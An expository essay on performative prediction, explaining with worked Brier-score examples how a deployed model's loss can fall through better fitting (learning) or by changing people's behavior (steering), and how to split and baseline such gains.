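# Separating better prediction from induced change when predictions influence outcomes

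## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. It can arise whenever people hear a forecast, or somebody acts on it, before the outcome happens. Economists argued about it for much of the twentieth century, mostly over price forecasts and election polls. Machine learning researchers took it up around 2020, by which time banks, schools and online platforms were using models' predictions about individual people directly in decisions about them.

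Suppose a video service's model estimates a probability of 0.9 that a viewer will watch a clip. Because the estimate is high, the service puts the clip at the top of the viewer's page, and the viewer watches it. This counts as a good prediction, even though the viewer may have watched only because the clip was at the top. In that case, the service did more to cause the viewing than to predict it. A log of predictions and outcomes would look the same whether or not the placement caused the viewing.

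A real case at Netflix suggests how much of such a success can be foresight. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to about two million US users. It compared the chance that a viewer whom Netflix targets with a title watches it with the chance that an average viewer watches the same title without any recommendation. Existing taste made up an estimated 51.3% of the gap, since the targeted viewers were more likely to watch anyway. The lift that a recommendation gives an average viewer made up 6.8%, and the extra lift among targeted viewers, who respond more strongly, made up 41.9%. Recommendations therefore caused a little under half of the gap. These shares depend on the model, though its estimates of what viewers switch to when recommendations change correlated at 0.86 with a randomized experiment. All six authors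 had worked for Netflix, one of them as a contractor. The shares also divide up viewing rather than prediction error, and splitting prediction error first requires some definitions.

### Loss, risk and the Brier score

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the squared loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. If a model forecasts a 0.9 probability that a viewer will watch a clip, the loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the viewer watches it and 0.81 if the viewer skips it. The average loss over a population is the model's risk. With squared loss on yes-or-no outcomes, this average is called the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for both answers, rain and no rain, so the original score runs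 from 0 to 2. The version common today counts only one answer and runs from 0 to 1.

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believed. Squared loss has that property. If rain comes with probability q, a forecast of p has an expected loss of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The honest forecast is the cheapest one. But the argument holds q fixed while p varies, which is fair enough for rain. A video service that promotes what it expects people to watch has some control over q, and then honesty need no longer be the cheapest policy.

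### Private and public predictions

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In the best-known reply, *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody affected hears them, from public ones, which can alter events. They then asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. Herbert Simon, also in 1954, asked the same question about election polls.

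All three concluded that a public forecast can be correct under certain conditions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the simplest form of the argument. The forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, and R(p) is the outcome, also between 0 and 1, that follows when somebody publishes p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. On a graph of R(p) against p, these correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve R starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. For forecasts of several quantities, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

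Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability of a jam on a road. If it publishes 0%, so many drivers take the road that a jam becomes 80% likely. If it publishes 100%, enough drivers avoid the road that a jam is only 20% likely. Between these two points, the likelihood of a jam falls linearly as the published probability rises. If the service publishes 80%, it will therefore see jams 32% of the time. If it publishes 50%, it will see jams 50% of the time.

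The result establishes that a correct forecast exists but gives no way of finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would have to know the whole response R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Responses can also jump, because school counselors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast can then produce a large change in what happens to the student.

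*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a small example of a jump that defeats the 1954 argument. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 when p is higher, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is correct on average. Perdomo also proved a much more general result. For outcomes within a bounded range, learning algorithms can efficiently find randomized forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, both overall and under a large set of finer checks, however irregularly outcomes respond to the forecast. This seems to refute Morgenstern's impossibility claim, but it doesn't establish whether such forecasts are any good.

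### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

Promoting a clip because the viewer will probably watch it makes them more likely to watch, which moves the outcome toward the forecast. Reporting that a road is clear moves the outcome away from the forecast, because drivers switch to that road and fill it. Palacio-Vera traces the difference to how people respond to one another. In some situations, such as choosing a road, people do better by doing the opposite of what they expect everyone else to do. In others, such as a bank run, they do better by doing the same, so a forecast of withdrawals gives them a reason to withdraw.

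A model's loss tends to fall when its predictions are self-fulfilling and rise when they are self-negating, but neither change shows whether the people concerned are better off. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients for whom a model predicts poor survival, and some of those patients die because they weren't treated, the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, Van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment, meaning that it ranks patients correctly by risk. The reverse happens when the purpose of a prediction is to prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, some US school districts estimate each student's chance of graduating so that they can help those at risk, a case used throughout the survey *Dissecting Performative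 Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). If the help works, students with low forecasts graduate and the model's loss goes up.

### The framework of performative prediction

The 1954 argument concerns one public number, but a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from features such as viewing history or income. It usually cannot predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private. The framework researchers now use for this case dates from 2020 and comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021).

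The symbol θ stands for a model, or strictly for the list of numbers that determines its predictions. The framework centers on the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that arises when model θ is in use. The distribution includes features because people may change them in response to the model. For example, loan applicants who learn how a bank scores them can change their credit card use to look safer, which shifts the bank's data even if nobody's ability to repay has changed.

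Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. (Perdomo and colleagues write the two arguments in the opposite order.) When θ and φ are the same model, this is the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), the loss a model incurs on the data its own deployment produces. Since θ appears twice, a new model can lower this risk by fitting the existing data better, called learning, or by shifting the data, called steering. A firm's performative power is how far it can shift the data.

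A model can be the best one in two senses. It is performatively stable if it is optimal on the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. It is a performative optimum if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. In an ordinary prediction problem, where D never changes, the best-fitting model meets both definitions. Once D responds to the deployed model, the stable model and the optimum can be different models, because the test for stability compares all models on the data that the stable model produces, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

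Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example carries over to the video service. Half of the viewers are keen on a clip and half are not. With no forecast in play, keen viewers watch with probability 0.5 + μ and the others with probability 0.5 − μ. The model forecasts 0.5 + θ for keen viewers and 0.5 − θ for the rest, and the service promotes accordingly, which moves the true probabilities a further εθ in the same directions. Perdomo and colleagues work out that the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting both μ and ε to 0.2 gives these figures:

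| Model | Forecast for keen viewers | Share who then watch | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to data from before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimum's forecasts are exaggerated, at 83.3% where 76.7% will watch, yet its loss is lower. The exaggeration makes the forecasts slightly less accurate, but it also pushes viewers toward behavior that is closer to certain and therefore easier to predict, and here the second effect is larger. Retraining on the optimum's own data would appear to correct the forecast by lowering it to 76.7%, but further rounds would bring it down to 75% and leave the loss higher than at the start.

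The gap can be much wider. In Perdomo's example with the jump at one half, the random mixture that is correct on average has a loss of about 0.25, the worst result available, while publishing 0 or 1 would give a loss of 0.01. Yet the mixture counts as stable, and the data it produces would give no reason to change it.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, one can fit the best model to data from the current deployment and see whether it beats the one in use. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would do on data that do not exist yet. Retraining also uses only current data, so if it converges, it converges to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does converge if the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum and the data respond gently and smoothly to changes in the model. In the video example,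 each round of retraining closes four fifths of the remaining distance. More recent work does not require the response to be smooth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm reaches stability, whatever the distribution map, provided that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also allows maps with jumps, for convex losses. A company that retrains regularly may well be at or near a stable point, but it cannot tell from its own logs how far that point is from the optimum.

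### What the basic framework leaves out

D(θ) depends only on θ, so the framework assigns a model the same data whether it is deployed in January or June, whatever ran in between. But people have memories and habits, and some hear of a change late. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of its examples, the population moves a fraction δ of the remaining way toward D(θ) in each round. If δ is 0.3 and the service keeps its new model in place, 30% of the eventual shift has happened after one round and about 66% after three, so an early measurement would miss most of the effect. The paper also constructs a case in which retraining fails to settle down because the population has memory, but would settle down if the population had none.

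The basic framework also attributes every change in the data to the model. In practice viewing shifts with the seasons, and competitors and new laws shift it too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add this outside movement by writing the data at time t as a mixture,

(1 − α)D(θ) + αP,

where P is a distribution that the model does not affect and both α and P may change over time. A larger α makes it easier for retraining to keep up with the model's own influence, since a smaller part of the data reacts to it. But the stable model and the optimum are then no longer fixed points on a map, and both drift as P drifts. For measurement the trouble is more basic. If a service switches models in late November and its loss falls in December, the holidays may have made viewers more predictable under either model, and a before-and-after comparison will credit the new model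 with the difference.

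## Splitting a fall in loss into learning and steering

To tell learning from steering, an analyst has to change either the model's predictions or the data while holding the other fixed. This means scoring one model on data generated while a different model was in use.

### The identity

Suppose a firm is considering model θ, and let φ be any other model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write the performative risk of θ as

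Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

(Their notation puts the model that shapes the data first.) The first term is the loss θ would have if people kept behaving as they do under φ. The bracket is the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). The two copies of Risk(θ, D(φ)) cancel, so the equation holds for every loss function and every choice of φ, and Hardt and colleagues call it a "tautology". They use it to compare two ways of choosing a model. A firm that trains on historical data minimizes only the first term, which they call ex-ante optimization. A firm that also runs experiments, or models how people will respond, can minimize the whole sum, which they call ex-post optimization. The lowest loss the ex-post firm can reach is never higher than the ex-ante firm's, because the ex-post firm can pick a model that makes people easier to predict.

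The identity splits one model's level of loss. Usually, though, people want to explain a difference: the old model had a loss of 0.25, the new one has 0.16, and somebody asks why. To split the difference, let φ be the old model and subtract both sides of the identity from its performative risk:

Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ)) = [Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))].

The first bracket is the learning gain, which compares two models on the same data. The second is the steering gain, which compares the same model on two sets of data. Either gain can be negative.

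The algebra holds for any two datasets, even if they differ only because of the holidays. The second bracket is therefore a steering gain only if the deployment is the sole reason the datasets differ. Similar splits in economics have the same limit. In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) describe them as measuring contributions in an accounting sense, which in general has no causal meaning.

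### A worked example

A video service has two groups of viewers, A and B, of equal size. While the old model is in use, 60% of group A and 40% of group B watch a clip. The old model forecasts 50% for everyone. The new model forecasts 80% for A and 20% for B. The service promotes the clip based on these forecasts, and as a result 80% of A and 20% of B watch it.

With the expected squared loss from the previous section, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), group A's loss for the new model on the old data is (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28, and group B's is the same by symmetry. The other combinations work out in the same way:

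| | Old data (60% and 40% watch) | New data (80% and 20% watch) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (forecasts 50% for all) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New model (forecasts 80% and 20%) | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In production, the service's loss falls by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16, for a total gain of 0.09. The learning gain is 0.25 − 0.28 = −0.03, and the steering gain is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12. So the new model forecasts the existing audience worse than a flat 50% for everybody, and the whole improvement comes from the change in viewing. Even the best possible forecasts for these two groups on the old data, 60% and 40%, have a loss of 0.24, so learning could have contributed at most 0.01.

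These gains are safer to report in units of loss than as percentages of the total. Here steering would account for 133% of the improvement and learning for −33%, and the percentages would be even more extreme if the total were close to zero.

The service observes the top-left and bottom-right cells by running each model. It can fill the bottom-left cell by shadow scoring, which means recording the new model's forecasts while the old model still decides what to promote. It can fill the top-right cell by scoring the old model on data from the new deployment.

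A real firm can also be in one of the two mixed cells. A bank might publish a simple scoring model, which applicants adapt to, but use another model to decide on loans. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, study this case and prove that a firm free to choose the two models separately can reach a lower loss than with any single model. In the coin example from the previous section, the best single model had a loss of 0.1833. If the service promoted the clip as though keen viewers were certain to watch and the others certain not to, 80% of the keen viewers and 20% of the others would watch. The service could then score itself on private forecasts of 80% and 20%, for a loss of 0.16. Anyone auditing such a firm needs to know both which model people responded to and which one produced the scores.

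### From a change in outcomes to a change in loss

Experiments on a platform usually measure effects on behavior, such as how many more people watch. A short derivation turns these into effects on the Brier score. Multiplying out the expected loss gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = p² + q(1 − 2p).

If deployment changes the outcome probability from q to q + Δ while the forecast p stays the same, the p² term doesn't move, and the loss changes by Δ(1 − 2p). Averaging over people gives the rule:

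change in a model's risk = average of (change in outcome probability) × (1 − 2 × prediction).

The steering gain is the negative of this quantity. Under the new model, the change is 0.2 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.12 for group A and −0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.12 for group B, which gives the steering gain of 0.12. For the old model, 1 − 2p is zero, so its loss stays at 0.25 however viewing changes.

The rule is exact and does not involve the original probability q, so an analyst only needs to know how much the deployment changed the likelihood of watching for people with each forecast. The average effect over everybody is not enough, because the steering gain depends on whether viewing rose among people with high forecasts in particular. In the example, 50% of people watch both before and after the deployment, so an analyst who measured only total viewing would find no effect and miss a steering gain of 0.12.

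By this rule, steering lowers the expected squared loss when it pushes people toward the outcome that the forecast already favors, so moving the true chance closer to the forecast can raise the loss. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance that a shopper will buy something, the true chance is 10%, and a promotion raises it to 30%. The forecast is now correct, but the expected loss has risen from 0.13 to 0.21, because a 30% event is harder to predict than a 10% one. Now suppose a school's model correctly gives a student a 30% chance of graduating, and extra help raises that chance to 50%. The expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.29. Steering made the first forecast accurate and the second inaccurate, but the loss rose by 0.08 in both cases because the forecast and the size of the effect were the same. If a service's forecasts all lie below 50%, as forecasts of clicks and purchases often do, steering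 lowers its loss only where it makes those events rarer.

The logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The same derivation works for this loss, with ln((1 − p)/p) in place of 1 − 2p. The size of this factor has no upper limit, so the steering gain is much more sensitive to small changes in behavior when forecasts are confident.

Both versions assume that each person's forecast stays the same when the data change, so they apply when deployment changes outcomes but not features. If people also change their features, as loan applicants do when they adjust their credit card use, their forecasts change too, and the analyst has to compute both risks in full.

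In such cases, dividing the steering gain further may be worthwhile. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) take a fixed model whose loss differs between two populations and separate the part due to a different mix of features from the part due to different outcomes for people with the same features. They measure the second part only on the kinds of people found in both populations, because a change in the model's errors can't be measured for a kind of person who appears in only one. Their method would split a steering gain in the same way if applied to D(φ) and D(θ), though they concede that part of the allocation is arbitrary.

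The two parts do not correspond exactly to gaming and real change. Suppose half of a bank's applicants use their cards lightly and repay 90% of the time, while the other half use them heavily and repay 60% of the time. If half of the heavy users cut back to impress the bank, and nobody's chance of repaying changes, the repayment rate among light users drops from 90% to 80%. The method would count this drop as a change in outcomes for people with the same features, although it results entirely from gaming.

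### When the order changes the answer

The split so far changes the model first and the data second. The reverse order moves the old model to the new data, then replaces it with the new model. The move leaves the loss at 0.25, as the top row shows, and the replacement lowers it to 0.16. In this order, steering contributes 0 and learning contributes 0.09, so the whole improvement counts as learning, whereas the first order made the new model look worse than a flat 50% forecast.

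A figure in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues shows the risk as a surface over a square, with the model being scored along one side and the model that produced the data along the other. Performative risk lies on the diagonal, where the two models are the same. An upgrade moves from one point on the diagonal to another. The split divides this move into two steps, one parallel to each side, and the order of the steps determines which off-diagonal corner they pass through.

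The two routes differ by the interaction term, which is the part of the gain that arises only when model and data change together:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Risk(φ, D(θ)) − Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In the example this is 0.28 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.12. Whichever change comes second receives it. The conversion rule gives it a simpler form for the Brier score when forecasts stay put. The steering gain is the average of Δ(2p − 1), so subtracting its value at the old forecasts from its value at the new ones leaves

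interaction = 2 × average of (change in outcome probability) × (change in prediction).

The interaction is positive when outcomes move in the same direction as the forecasts, and negative when they move in the opposite direction. Analysts who study self-fulfilling or self-negating forecasts should therefore expect the order to matter, because the interaction measures the tendency they are studying.

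The interaction becomes negligible for small updates. Suppose the service moves its forecasts only a tenth of the way, to 53% and 47%, and viewing also moves a tenth of the way, to 62% and 38%. Changing the model first gives a learning gain of 0.0051 and a steering gain of 0.0012. Changing the data first gives a learning gain of 0.0063 and a steering gain of 0. The interaction has shrunk to a hundredth of its former size, while the total gain has shrunk only to about a fourteenth. For an infinitely small update, the split no longer depends on which change comes first. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) derives the slope of the performative risk under a fairly general model of how people respond. The slope has one term for the change in predictions and one for the change in data, with no interaction term.

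One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the results from both. This gives the Shapley value, which in game theory is each contributor's average contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to attribute a change in a model's performance to several distribution shifts at once, where the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of shifts. Here there are only two contributors, and the averages are 0.03 for learning and 0.06 for steering.

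| Method | Learning | Steering | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then data | −0.03 | 0.12 | |
| Data first, then model | 0.09 | 0 | |
| Average of the two orders | 0.03 | 0.06 | |
| Joint effect kept separate | −0.03 | 0 | 0.12 |

### The same problem in wage gaps

Social scientists have long had this difficulty with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap in average pay into a part explained by workers' characteristics and a part left unexplained. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised the method in 1955, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced it to labor economics in 1973. Suppose men average ten years of experience and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women average eight years and earn $1 an hour for each. The gap is $12 an hour. The two extra years of experience explain $4 of it at men's rates and $2 at women's rates. The algebra is the same for a fall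 in loss. The rates of pay correspond to the model, which turns a person's data into a loss, and the workers' experience corresponds to the data. Learning therefore corresponds to the unexplained part and steering to the explained part.

The choice of rates can change the sign of a component as well as its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care records. With linear regression, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 subsets when they switched the reference group. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, this happened in 76 subsets, and in 19 of those at least one of the conflicting estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage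 points higher for men. Men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap with women as the reference but subtracted 0.7 with men as the reference, though the second figure was not significant. Quintero and colleagues also proved that such reversals can persist even with unlimited data. They recommend always reporting both directions, and they are wary of the average because it can be small and positive either when both figures are or when two large figures of opposite sign nearly cancel. In the video example, you can't tell from the averaged learning gain of 0.03 that the new model fits the old data worse than its predecessor did.

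Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers to keep the joint effect as a third term, as in the last row of the table above, and takes two arguments for this from Martin Biewen. The first is that the result doesn't depend on an assumed sequence of changes, which helps when the true sequence is unknown. The second is that a joint effect belongs to neither factor. For example, a cup of instant coffee needs both powder and water, but a split by order would attribute all the pleasure to whichever was added last. In Naszodi's data on whether people marry partners with the same level of education, the estimated effect of changing preferences in Romania between 1977 and 1992 turns from negative to positive if the joint effect is added to it. Biewen (2014), in *A general decomposition formula with interaction effects*, extends the three-term version to any number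 of factors.

### Which order answers which question

Biewen's first argument is weaker for a deployed model than for marriages or hospitals. Quintero and colleagues found no natural direction between two hospitals, because neither is a changed version of the other. A deployment does have a direction, because the firm changes its predictions and people then respond to them. If they respond slowly, the bottom-left cell may even appear in the service's records, with the loss rising toward 0.28 after launch and then falling to 0.16 as viewing habits change.

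Changing the model first is also better for finding out how much of the fall in loss comes from the new model's influence on people, because the steering gain then depends only on the new model's forecasts and the two sets of data. Suppose the old model had forecast 60% and 40%, with viewing unchanged. Its loss would have been 0.24 on the old data and 0.20 on the new. Changing the model first would still give a steering gain of 0.12, but changing the data first would give 0.04 instead of 0. A measure of the new model's influence should not depend on the forecasts of a model no longer in use. Here, "learning gain" and "steering gain" without qualification therefore refer to the split that changes the model first.

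The second argument, about the coffee, still holds. A steering gain of 0.12 means that the new model's loss would have been 0.12 higher without the change in viewing. The same change need not lower the loss under other forecasts, and in the top row of the table it didn't.

Changing the data first instead measures how much the loss would rise if the service went back to the old forecasts while its audience stayed as it now is. The rise is 0.09, which could matter to a team deciding what to do next but is easy to misread. A common check is to score a retired model on current data as a benchmark for its replacement. In the example, the old model would score 0.25 and the new one 0.16, which would seem to prove that the new model forecasts far better, even though it helped bring about the behavior on which both are tested.

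The average suits cases where two parties want to share the credit and neither has a claim to go first, such as a team that builds the forecasts and a team that decides how to promote clips. It is also the split that would result if the service moved from the old forecasts to the new ones in very many tiny steps and viewing adjusted at each step. The learning gains would then add up to 0.03 and the steering gains to 0.06, though few services change their models this way. Publishing all four risks takes no extra work and lets readers calculate whichever split they need.

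### Choosing a baseline

All of these splits use the old model's data as the unsteered baseline. A firm usually has those data already, and they are suited to asking what an upgrade did. But the splits measure only the change in steering from one model to the next. Suppose the service later brings in a third model that leaves viewing at 80% and 20%. Its steering gain relative to the second model's data is zero, although viewing is still just as far from the original 60% and 40%.

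With this baseline, the totals also depend on how often the firm updates its model. Suppose the service reaches the 80% and 20% model in ten equal steps instead of one, with viewing moving in proportion, and measures each step against the data from the step before. The steering gains then add up to 0.066 and the learning gains to 0.024, compared with 0.12 and −0.03 for a single step. The first model, the last model and the audience's behavior under each are the same in both cases.

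A fixed baseline removes that loophole. Let D₀ be one distribution, chosen in advance, and let S(m) be the amount by which model m's loss falls between D₀ and its own data, Risk(m, D₀) − Risk(m, D(m)). Then

total gain = [Risk(φ, D₀) − Risk(θ, D₀)] + [S(θ) − S(φ)].

The first bracket compares the two models on the baseline data, and the second compares how much each model lowered its loss by moving people away from the baseline. Over a series of upgrades, the intermediate models cancel out, so their number doesn't matter. If D₀ is D(φ), the formula becomes the ordinary split.

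The obvious fixed baseline is a group of people for whom the firm makes no predictions. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) uses a theoretical version of this baseline. It measures how far a sequence of forecasts moves the average of a yes-or-no outcome from where it would be without any performative effect. In practice, people who get no predictions are always subject to some other policy, and a report should say which. A video service might fill their pages with the most popular clips or with a random selection, and the two would lead to different viewing. In a school without a model, counselors still choose whom to help.

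Fortin and colleagues use trade unions to illustrate a more serious problem. Non-union wages today are a poor guide to wages in a world without unions, because abolishing unions would also change what non-union workers earn. Similarly, viewers without recommendations still choose from a catalog that the recommendations have shaped. Hardt and colleagues point out that video makers may adjust the length, type and description of their videos to suit the model. A group without predictions shows what happens when a few people leave the system while everyone else stays, so it can measure only part of the system's total influence.

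When a firm scores a model on private predictions, the data still depend on which model, if any, is live, so private predictions are not a separate baseline. If the firm records the new model's private predictions while the old model is live, it measures Risk(θ, D(φ)). If it records them for people who receive no recommendations, it measures the risk on the no-prediction baseline.

### Is any baseline neutral?

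A critic might object that none of these choices is neutral. Large platforms have been recommending things for years, so earlier models could have produced the 60% and 40% in the old data. Some of what counts as learning would then just be fitting the effects of earlier steering.

The objection is right about the interpretation, and the choice of baseline can change the split considerably. Suppose half of each group would have watched the clip with no history of recommendations. On that baseline the old model's loss is still 0.25, but the new model's is 0.34. The learning gain drops from −0.03 to −0.09 and the steering gain rises from 0.12 to 0.18, while the total stays at 0.09. So the claim that steering contributed 0.12 is incomplete unless it names the baseline, and it would be a mistake to treat D(φ) as a record of what people really like.

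The split can still be meaningful, because the steering gain against D(φ) is the effect of switching from one model to another, and that effect can exist whatever caused the starting point. Similarly, a trial of a new drug against an old one is informative even if the patients have been taking the old one for years. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the distribution map in the basic framework has no memory, so the history cannot matter there.

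Real people do have memories, which limits the defense in two ways. First, the groups being compared must have the same past, and each must be exposed to one of the models over the same period. Otherwise, the difference between them will include lasting effects of earlier models. Second, the result applies only to people with that past. Because the forecasts are known, the past can alter the steering gain in the conversion rule only through Δ, the size of the response. Viewers whom earlier models have already pushed most of the way to 80% have little further to go, so the same new model would show a smaller steering gain with them than with newcomers.

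Memory also means that turning the predictions off does not bring back an untouched population, because people who have relied on recommendations for years will keep some of the habits they formed. A firm can measure how fast those habits fade by leaving the predictions off for a while and seeing whether viewing in that group keeps drifting. This experiment cannot show what people would have watched if the service had never recommended anything. Estimating that requires a model of how people form their tastes, or data from newcomers who resemble the long-standing users.

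## Which component of the error steering removes

A steering gain does not show whether people moved closer to their forecasts or became easier to predict. Splitting the expected Brier score into two terms separates these effects. If p is the forecast and q is the true chance of the outcome for people with given features, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The average of q(1 − q) is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor using those features would incur on those data. The average of (p − q)² is the model's mean squared distance from that predictor.

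### Two ways to divide the same gain

In the two-group example, the old deployment had a loss of 0.25. Of this, 0.24 was irreducible and 0.01 was distance, because the model forecast 50% for both groups when 60% of one and 40% of the other watched. The new deployment had an irreducible loss of 0.16 and no distance. So 0.08 of the 0.09 improvement came from viewing becoming easier to predict.

The learning and steering split of the same gain was −0.03 and 0.12. That split asks whether the model or the data changed the loss, while this one asks which kind of loss changed. The two can be combined:

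| | Fall in irreducible loss | Fall in distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning gain | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Steering gain | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The top row has a zero because irreducible loss depends on the data and the features, so swapping one model for another on the same data can't change it. If the deployment is the only reason the data changed, any fall in irreducible loss is therefore due to steering. But steering can also reduce the distance, and a third of the steering gain here came from viewers whose behavior shifted toward forecasts that had been wrong.

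This only works if the analyst uses the same features throughout. Suppose group A, 60% of whom watched, were a mixture in which half had a 90% chance of watching and half had a 30% chance. A new feature that distinguished the two halves would lower the group's irreducible loss from 0.24 to 0.15 without changing anyone's behavior, so the reduction would be due to learning. An analyst comparing models with different features should compute the irreducible loss using all the models' features combined.

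With many features, the analyst has to estimate q. Grouping people by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with its outcomes is a weaker check, because it only tests calibration. The old model was perfectly calibrated, since it gave everyone 50% and half of all viewers watched, but it missed the difference between the groups. A flexible model fitted to each dataset and scored on fresh data from the same source gives a better estimate, though on average its loss will be somewhat above the true irreducible loss.

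*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related quantity called performative excess risk. It is a model's loss on the data its deployment produces, minus the lowest loss any available model could reach on the same data. In the earlier coin example, it is zero for the stable model and 0.0044 for the performative optimum, even though the optimum has the lower total loss. A low excess risk means that a model fits the data it produces well, but it doesn't measure how much the model made those data easier to fit.

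### A platform that predicts and then pushes

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, analyze how a platform could lower its prediction error by changing what people do. The platform trains a model on people it has not tried to influence and predicts what each user will do. It then pushes users toward those predictions, for example with notifications, rewards or changes to what they see, and compares the predictions with the resulting behavior. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any platform does this, and think it would more likely happen by accident, through automated personalization, than by design.

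Shmueli and Tafti describe the push using the do-operator, which they borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Users who received a notification may differ from other users because the platform chose whom to notify, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the notification's effect. The notation do(B) means that someone sets the action B from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The modified outcome for a user with features x is y | do(B), x. Shmueli and Tafti point out that do(y) would be wrong because a platform cannot set a user's behavior directly. It can only choose its own action, which affects the user's state of mind and, through that, the behavior.

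Without a push, the expected squared error for people with features x has three parts:

expected error = σ² + Bias² + Var(f̂).

Here f̂ is the prediction, and σ² is the noise, meaning the variation in behavior among people with the same features. Bias is the true average minus the average prediction over many possible training samples (textbooks usually reverse the sign). Var(f̂) is how much the prediction would vary from one training sample to another. The noise is the irreducible loss, and the other two parts make up the expected distance from the best predictor. With the push, Shmueli and Tafti obtain

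expected error = σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var(f̂),

where σ̃² is the noise after the push and CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average change in behavior that the push causes among people with features x.

One example is a ride-sharing platform that predicts risky driving from distance traveled by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The platform can make driving riskier by getting drivers to use its app at the wheel. Suppose drivers at some distance average 40 risky acts a month and the model predicts 50. If the noise variance is 100 and the training sample is very large, the expected squared error is 100 + 10² = 200. Distracting the drivers until they average 50 lowers the error to 100. The model is no better, but its measured accuracy improves because the drivers have become more dangerous. Pushing them on to 60 brings the error back to 200. In general,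 if the noise stays the same, shifting the average in the direction of the prediction lowers the error as long as the shift is less than twice the original gap between them.

Shmueli and Tafti derive this for numerical outcomes and leave yes-or-no outcomes to later work. For the Brier score, the missing step is short. If a push changes the chance of an outcome from q to q + Δ, then

change in distance = Δ² + 2Δ(q − p),

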